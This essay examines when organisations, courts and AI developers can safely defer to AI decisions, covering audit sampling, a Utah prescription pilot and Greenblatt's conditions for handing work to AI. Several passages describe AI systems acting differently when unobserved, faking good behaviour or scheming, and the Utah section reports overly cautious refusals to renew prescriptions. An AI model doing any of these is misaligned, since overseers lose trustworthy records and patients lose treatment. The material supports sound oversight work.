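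A government agency's decision counts as arbitrary and capricious if the agency relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, or ignored an important part of the problem. In *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review, Arvind Salem argues that an agency using AI can't know whether it has done either, because the explanation a model gives may not be the real reason for its output. Buying the model from a vendor makes this worse, since the contract may keep the training data secret. Salem gives the example of an Arkansas algorithm that cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems".

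Human officials can hide their reasons too, so courts check whether the agency followed a sound procedure. Salem doubts that this is enough for AI. Courts tolerate hidden reasons in officials because government can't do without people, but an agency can choose not to use AI. Officials also swear oaths and have legal protection if they report wrongdoing.

He gives too little weight to testing. An agency can use paired files to check whether a factor affects a model's decisions, which it can't reliably do with an official. Racist remarks in the training data are a reason to run such tests, but they don't prove that race influenced a particular decision. An agency that has run no tests is in a much weaker position, and a court could reasonably hold the lack of testing against it.

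Orbea and Froude take a middle position in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, proposing that courts vary how strictly they review an agency's use of AI. Courts would review more strictly when Congress has given the agency broad discretion, when AI does substantive work such as drafting a rule, and when the subject affects people's rights or safety. They would review less strictly when AI finds documents or summarises them for an expert. Broad discretion normally earns an agency more deference, but Orbea and Froude reason that a broad mandate requires more value judgments. Congress entrusted those judgments to the agency and not to a model, so they think courts should defer least to AI on judgment calls.

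Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) instead proposes letting agencies earn deference by having their AI systems audited. An agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording what each system does, where its data came from, how accurate it is for different groups, how testers tried to make it fail, and who is responsible for it. If an independent auditor confirmed that the agency met set standards, courts would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable. Challengers could still win by proving a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit missed. An agency that skipped the audit would face more sceptical review.

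This proposal answers part of Salem's objection, because it relies on measured behaviour more than on the model's account of itself. But a benefits system that passes its audit can still misread one claimant's medical letter, so someone still has to check individual files. Caputo accepts that an agency's own auditors may share its blind spots, so he would add outside government auditors and central review of the most important systems. He says the proposal fails if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems.

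He would also monitor the people who review the AI's recommendations. If an official approves them faster than anyone could read them, never overrides one, or seems to override at random, he would count that as evidence that human oversight isn't meaningful. Speed is the most convincing of these signs. Never overriding is weaker evidence, because if a system errs on 1% of files, a careful official who reviews 100 of them has about a 37% chance of seeing no errors.

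### Company directors who rely on AI

One argument is that company directors who rely on AI keep the protection of the business judgment rule only if they exercise judgment themselves. *Aronson v. Lewis* supports this, because the Delaware Supreme Court said the rule has no role where directors have "abdicated their functions". If a court defers to the directors and the directors defer to an AI system, nobody has examined whether the decision makes sense.

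Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. The statute refers to experts as persons, so an AI system probably doesn't qualify. A board would be safer relying on an officer or adviser who had used the system and checked its work. Even then, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* requires "good faith, not blind, reliance" on a report.

Suppose an AI system values a company at $50 a share and recommends accepting an offer at that price. Directors who ask what data it used, check how the value changes if sales grow more slowly, and compare it with a banker's estimate have exercised judgment, even if they accept the offer. Directors who read only the recommendation before voting probably haven't. They shouldn't have to reproduce the valuation, since courts don't expect that when a banker prepares it. As AI forecasts improve, shareholders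 might also argue that a board was badly informed because it ignored one.

A board can leave routine decisions such as refunds to an AI agent without considering each one. The board still decides whether to use the agent, what limits to set and how to learn of failures. Under *In re Caremark* (1996), Delaware directors must make a good-faith effort to have a reporting system that brings serious problems to their attention.

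## Changing the degree of deference as a record builds up

An organisation rarely knows how good an AI agent is when it first deploys it. It can start with strict review and relax the requirements as evidence comes in, provided it decides beforehand what evidence would justify each step and what would reverse it.

### A procedure for the refund shop

At first, the supervisor also decides every judgment call, recording a decision before seeing the agent's and before any customer gets an answer. If the decisions differ, the supervisor notes whether they are firmly convinced that the agent is wrong. A second experienced clerk then settles each disagreement without knowing who gave which answer. The clerk also checks a sample of the files on which the supervisor and agent agreed, since both may be wrong.

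The shop can use these records to calculate the agent's error rate and the supervisor's repair and corruption rates. It can also estimate what clear-error review would have achieved by counting only the changes the supervisor was firmly convinced of. It can then use the crossover points between the standards to choose one.

The repair rate takes longest to measure, because only the agent's wrong decisions count towards it. If the agent errs on 10% of 300 files, the shop has only about 30 wrong decisions to measure it from. If the measured repair rate is 45%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 63%. Planting some files with known errors gives a better estimate sooner.

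If the results support a narrower standard, the shop can first let decisions take effect and have the supervisor read every file afterwards. Later, the supervisor can switch to reading a random sample. Before it relaxes anything, the shop should write down which events will bring back stricter review, because a manager who has got used to the savings will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

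| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A new model version or new instructions | Test the new version on fresh files and restart the audit count |
| A new kind of case, such as refunds on rented goods | Re-decide every case of that kind, and leave the rest alone |
| Too many errors in the monthly audit | Go back one stage |
| A serious failure | Stop similar decisions until someone finds the cause, then re-decide them all for a while |

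### How many decisions to audit

Suppose the agent gets a share p of its decisions wrong. The chance that n randomly chosen decisions contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a clean audit leaves plausible, the shop sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the shop audits 300 random decisions and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the agent errs on less than 1% of decisions. An agent with a higher error rate would get through 300 audited decisions without an error less than 5% of the time.

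If the sample contains one error, the rate could still be below 1%, but the shop needs 473 audits to support the same claim. With two errors, it needs 628. The shop should fix the sample size and the permitted number of errors at the start, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps adding files until the results look good. Requiring zero errors would also reject many good agents, since one that errs on 0.5% of decisions has only a 22% chance of passing 300 audits.

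The formula assumes that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor catches only 70% of them, 300 clean audits support an error rate below about 1.4%. The sample also has to come from the kind of request the claim covers. If the shop draws its 300 files from all its requests, only about 90 will be judgment calls, and a clean result supports an error rate below about 3.3% for judgment calls.

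Monthly audits can be smaller, because they are meant to detect a change. Suppose the shop audits 50 decisions a month and tightens review after three or more errors. An agent that errs on 1% of decisions will set off a false alarm in about 1.4% of months. If its error rate jumps to 10%, the audit has an 89% chance of catching the change in the first month, but if the rate rises only to 5%, the audit has a 46% chance.

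### What clean audits can't show

Audits of this size are almost useless for detecting rare disasters. Suppose the agent emails the shop's whole customer list to a stranger in one decision out of 100,000. An audit of 300 decisions has about a 0.3% chance of including such an email. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the shop would need to check about 300,000 decisions and find no such email, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes a file. It would do better to deny the agent access to the customer list.

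The arithmetic also holds only if the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. If the shop picks files at random after the agent has decided them, the agent can't know which ones to be careful with. Invented test files lack this protection. So does the opening stage, because an agent might be able to tell that a supervisor is reviewing everything. If an agent makes no errors when it expects review and errs on 5% of decisions when it doesn't, even 10,000 clean results from the opening stage would not reveal the 5% error rate.

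In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt lists several ways an AI system with a good record could still behave badly later. It might fake good behaviour deliberately, or notice that it is being tested and act differently without any plan to deceive. Someone might have tampered with its training data, or might hijack it with malicious inputs after the tests are over. Random audits of live work guard against the first two better than staged tests do, but they can't detect a hijacking that happens after the audit.

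### A prescription pilot in Utah

Utah is trying staged review on medical decisions. In January 2026, the state let the health technology company Doctronic use an AI system to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The system may not start new prescriptions or renew controlled drugs, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

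1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The system must show "consistent safety" in each phase before the next begins, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The agreement's benchmarks include how often doctors agree with the AI, but the agreement gives no minimum score, so the company and the state could disagree about whether the system has passed.

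The pilot was still in phase one seven months after launch, so it provides evidence about how to begin, but not yet about whether relaxing review is safe. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate. Doctors considered 31% of the AI's decisions not to renew overly cautious.

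The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor. Only disputed renewals got a second look, so a bad renewal that the first doctor passed counts as a good one. The doctors worked from information that the AI had gathered, so they probably would not have noticed if it had failed to ask about a symptom. They were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has since started an independent review.

But 91% agreement doesn't mean 9% of the recommendations were wrong. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, says reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a useful comparison for judgment calls, where two competent people often differ. The shop could measure how often two experienced clerks choose the same refund and stop expecting the agent to agree with its supervisor more often than that.

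The state has also tightened the rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, had come off the list after safety concerns, while the rest of the pilot continued. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board had asked the state to suspend the pilot, but officials refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal.

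Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how often it had been too cautious. That might help patients, but the tuned system would be a new version, so the agreement rates collected so far would not apply to it.

### When the agent changes

A new version can be much worse than the one it replaces. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites an agent built to test scientific hypotheses. When researchers replaced its underlying model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, the agent's false positive rate on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 78%.

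Testing each version once at 95% confidence isn't enough if there are many versions. If a developer proposes 20 bad versions and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing the same test files is also a problem because developers adjust the agent until it does well on those files. In the extreme case, an agent could memorise the right answer to every test file and get everything else wrong.

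Sun and colleagues propose "continual validation" to deal with both problems. Before a new version goes live, the validator freezes it and runs it on freshly simulated data in which any positive finding would be wrong. The validator then calculates the highest false-positive rate consistent with the results, and accepts the version only if that rate is below a limit. Each version faces a stricter test than the last, because the r-th version gets a share of the total permitted risk proportional to 1/r². These shares never add up to more than the total, however many versions there are, so the chance of ever approving a bad one stays below that total.

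The shop could use the same idea in its audits. If it accepts a 5% risk of ever approving a version that errs on more than 1% of decisions, the first version needs about 348 error-free results and the tenth needs about 806. The required number grows slowly, but the increase is still a reason not to change the agent every week.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on two AI analysts, one deciding whether two drug products are equivalent and the other whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten rounds of changes to each, and the target was a false-positive rate of at most 5%. The rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% without validation, but never exceeded 4.5% and 4.4% with continual validation. The analysts' ability to detect real effects was then 82% and 96% of what the best acceptable updates would have given them.

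The guarantee covers only the situations the simulation includes, and only one kind of error. It also needs an unlimited supply of cases with known answers. A computer can generate drug trials in which the products really differ, or refund requests for gift cards, but it can't generate a hospital letter along with the one correct refund. For judgment calls, people would have to decide the new test cases first, so frequent updates would take a lot of their time.

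### When one error makes another more likely

Monthly audits are too slow for an agent that goes wrong partway through a long task. If a coding agent misreads a test result, it may edit the wrong file and then misread the output of that edit as well. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model this with a Hawkes process, a formula first used for events that come in bursts:

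current error rate = usual rate + extra risk from each past error, fading with time

In an invented example, an agent usually makes one error every 100 minutes. Each error raises the rate by four errors per 100 minutes, and that increase halves every ten minutes. Just after an error, the rate is five times the usual one. After 20 minutes without another error, it is twice the usual one. A person who took over at the first error could reasonably hand the work back some time after that.

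To see whether real errors follow this pattern, Yan and colleagues fitted models to logs of coding agents and tested them on 78 other sessions containing 52 errors. Models that used past errors predicted later ones better than matching models that didn't. The gain was modest, equivalent to assigning each error about a fifth more likelihood on average. The advantage was similar in 950 runs of a second benchmark.

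The pattern doesn't prove that one error causes the next, since some tasks may be harder throughout. If an early mistake is misleading the agent, correcting its notes may be enough, but if the task is too hard for it, the person should finish the job. Yan and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and their error labels provisional.

They also trained a system to decide when a human should take control, how carefully the human should check, and when to hand control back. It scored better than leaving either the human or the AI in charge throughout, but only in simulated projects. The simulated supervisor learns of each error promptly, whereas in the shop an error may go unnoticed until the next audit, when the extra risk has already faded or caused harm.

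The result matters less for refunds, where the agent starts afresh with each customer and one mistake needn't lead to another. For long tasks, it supports also having a person check the agent's notes and next few steps straight after any visible error, even a harmless one.

### Keeping reviewers attentive and skilled

As an agent improves, it becomes harder to get paid reviewers to check its work properly. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human–AI contracting paradox. Reviewing takes effort, and when the AI is almost always right, a reviewer who skips it almost always gets the same result. The pay needed to keep reviewers careful therefore rises sharply as errors become rarer.

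*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) gives a more general version. If the AI errs with probability p and a careful reviewer catches an error with probability q, the final answer is wrong with probability p(1 − q). Careful review therefore raises the chance of a right answer by only pq. If reviewers are paid only for the accuracy of the final answers, the cost of getting them to make any effort grows without limit as p approaches zero.

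Suppose a proper check of a refund catches 80% of errors and takes effort that the supervisor values at $1, while a quick glance catches none. The shop pays the supervisor a bonus for each file that turns out right. If p is the agent's error rate, the bonus must be at least $1/(0.8p) to make checking worthwhile. That is $12.50 when the agent errs on 10% of files, $125 at 1% and $1,250 at 0.1%. The shop would pay this bonus on nearly every file, since nearly every file turns out right.

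According to Wharton, managers might rationally delay better AI, accept its occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Wharton advises them to reward oversight explicitly and to choose AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that reviewers know where to look.

The shop could also pay the supervisor for catching planted errors instead of for overall accuracy. If it plants errors in 5% of the files and pays $25 for each one caught, a careful supervisor earns an average of $1 a file, however good the agent becomes. The shop would have to deduct something for false alarms, or the supervisor could earn the bonus by rejecting everything. It would have to make sure no planted error reached a customer.

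Reviewers may also lose the skill to judge a case themselves. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this with a formula it credits to Singh and colleagues. People gain skill from cases they work on where the AI fails, and lose skill on cases they leave to the AI. The share of cases they must work on to keep their skill constant is:

γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from a failure, and γ is how fast they forget. If people learn 20 times as fast as they forget, they must work on about 33% of cases when the AI fails on 10% of them, and on 83% of cases when it fails on 1%. For radiology, the paper's figure is more than 90% of cases.

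These figures come from a model, not from measurements of real reviewers, and they assume that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. *The Institutional Window* shows that a more reliable AI still requires more human practice as long as such cases teach less than failures do, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how much less they teach. If a case the AI got right teaches half as much as a failure, the two shares in the example become about 8% and 9%. A supervisor who decides audited files before seeing the agent's answer probably learns something from all of them, so blind audits may preserve much of the skill that full re-decision would. The shop can check this by giving its supervisors the same kind of test files every year.

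### Handing over work that nobody can check

Staged deference depends on people being able to tell when a decision was wrong. Greenblatt considers work where they often can't, including research on making more advanced AI systems safe. He defines full deference as letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, manage outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. He expects that refusing to defer will become increasingly impractical as AI improves, because developers who insist on checking everything will fall behind those who don't.

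Greenblatt sets demanding conditions for such a handover:

- The systems must not be scheming, which means secretly working against the people who rely on them.
- They must try to do good work even when nobody can check it, and remain trustworthy through the equivalent of years of labour.
- Their judgment should match that of the best human experts in AI safety, including on confusing questions with little feedback.
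- They must stay correctable by some group of people, and leave long-run questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth, to humans.

Greenblatt would hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, since more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. The first systems wouldn't have to be perfect, because good enough ones should make their successors more trustworthy, and those successors should do the same. He calls the range of good enough starting points a "Basin of Good Deference" and is fairly confident that something like it exists. Given a good start, he thinks the chance that the systems would manage the risks is probably above 90%, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers.

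That estimate is a personal judgment, and it leaves out much of the danger. Greenblatt mostly assumes that other work has already ruled out scheming and misleading tests, though he says scheming accounts for a large part of the difficulty. He also says that deferring in a rush would be hugely risky and that gaining more time would be far better. He argues for preparing to defer in case people have no better choice.

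A clean record helps less here than it does in the shop. Developers can test the systems on problems that experts can check, but then have to assume that good behaviour carries over to problems that experts can't check. They may also be unable to return to stricter review after a serious failure, because the failure could be the loss of human control. Partial deference avoids some of these problems. Developers could leave well-tested kinds of research to AI systems while people still make the strategic decisions. Greenblatt expects such arrangements to be important well before full deference.

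### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much decision-making power people should ever give up. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills attributed this to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

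It also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had argued in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Supporters of this view, who use self-driving cars as an example, argue that once a system is demonstrably safer than people, refusing to use it leads to more deaths. But Amodei had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions.

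Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the expectation of a handover is "extraordinarily common" among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

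Amodei rejected the report the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks more autonomy is clearly desirable in many cases, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

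Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with that criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Anthropic's spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

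These companies all sell increasingly autonomous AI systems and have a commercial interest in sounding responsible. In the words quoted, the executives propose neither letting AI govern nor having people make every decision themselves. They don't say where a task ends and governing begins. In his 2024 essay, which Mills also cites, Amodei imagines one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what the systems think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using rules derived from human values.

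An audited record can support letting a system drive, because people broadly agree on what a crash is. It is much weaker support for letting a system allocate an economy's resources. Two auditors could review the same 300 allocation decisions, and one could find no errors while the other found 200, because they disagree about what people deserve.
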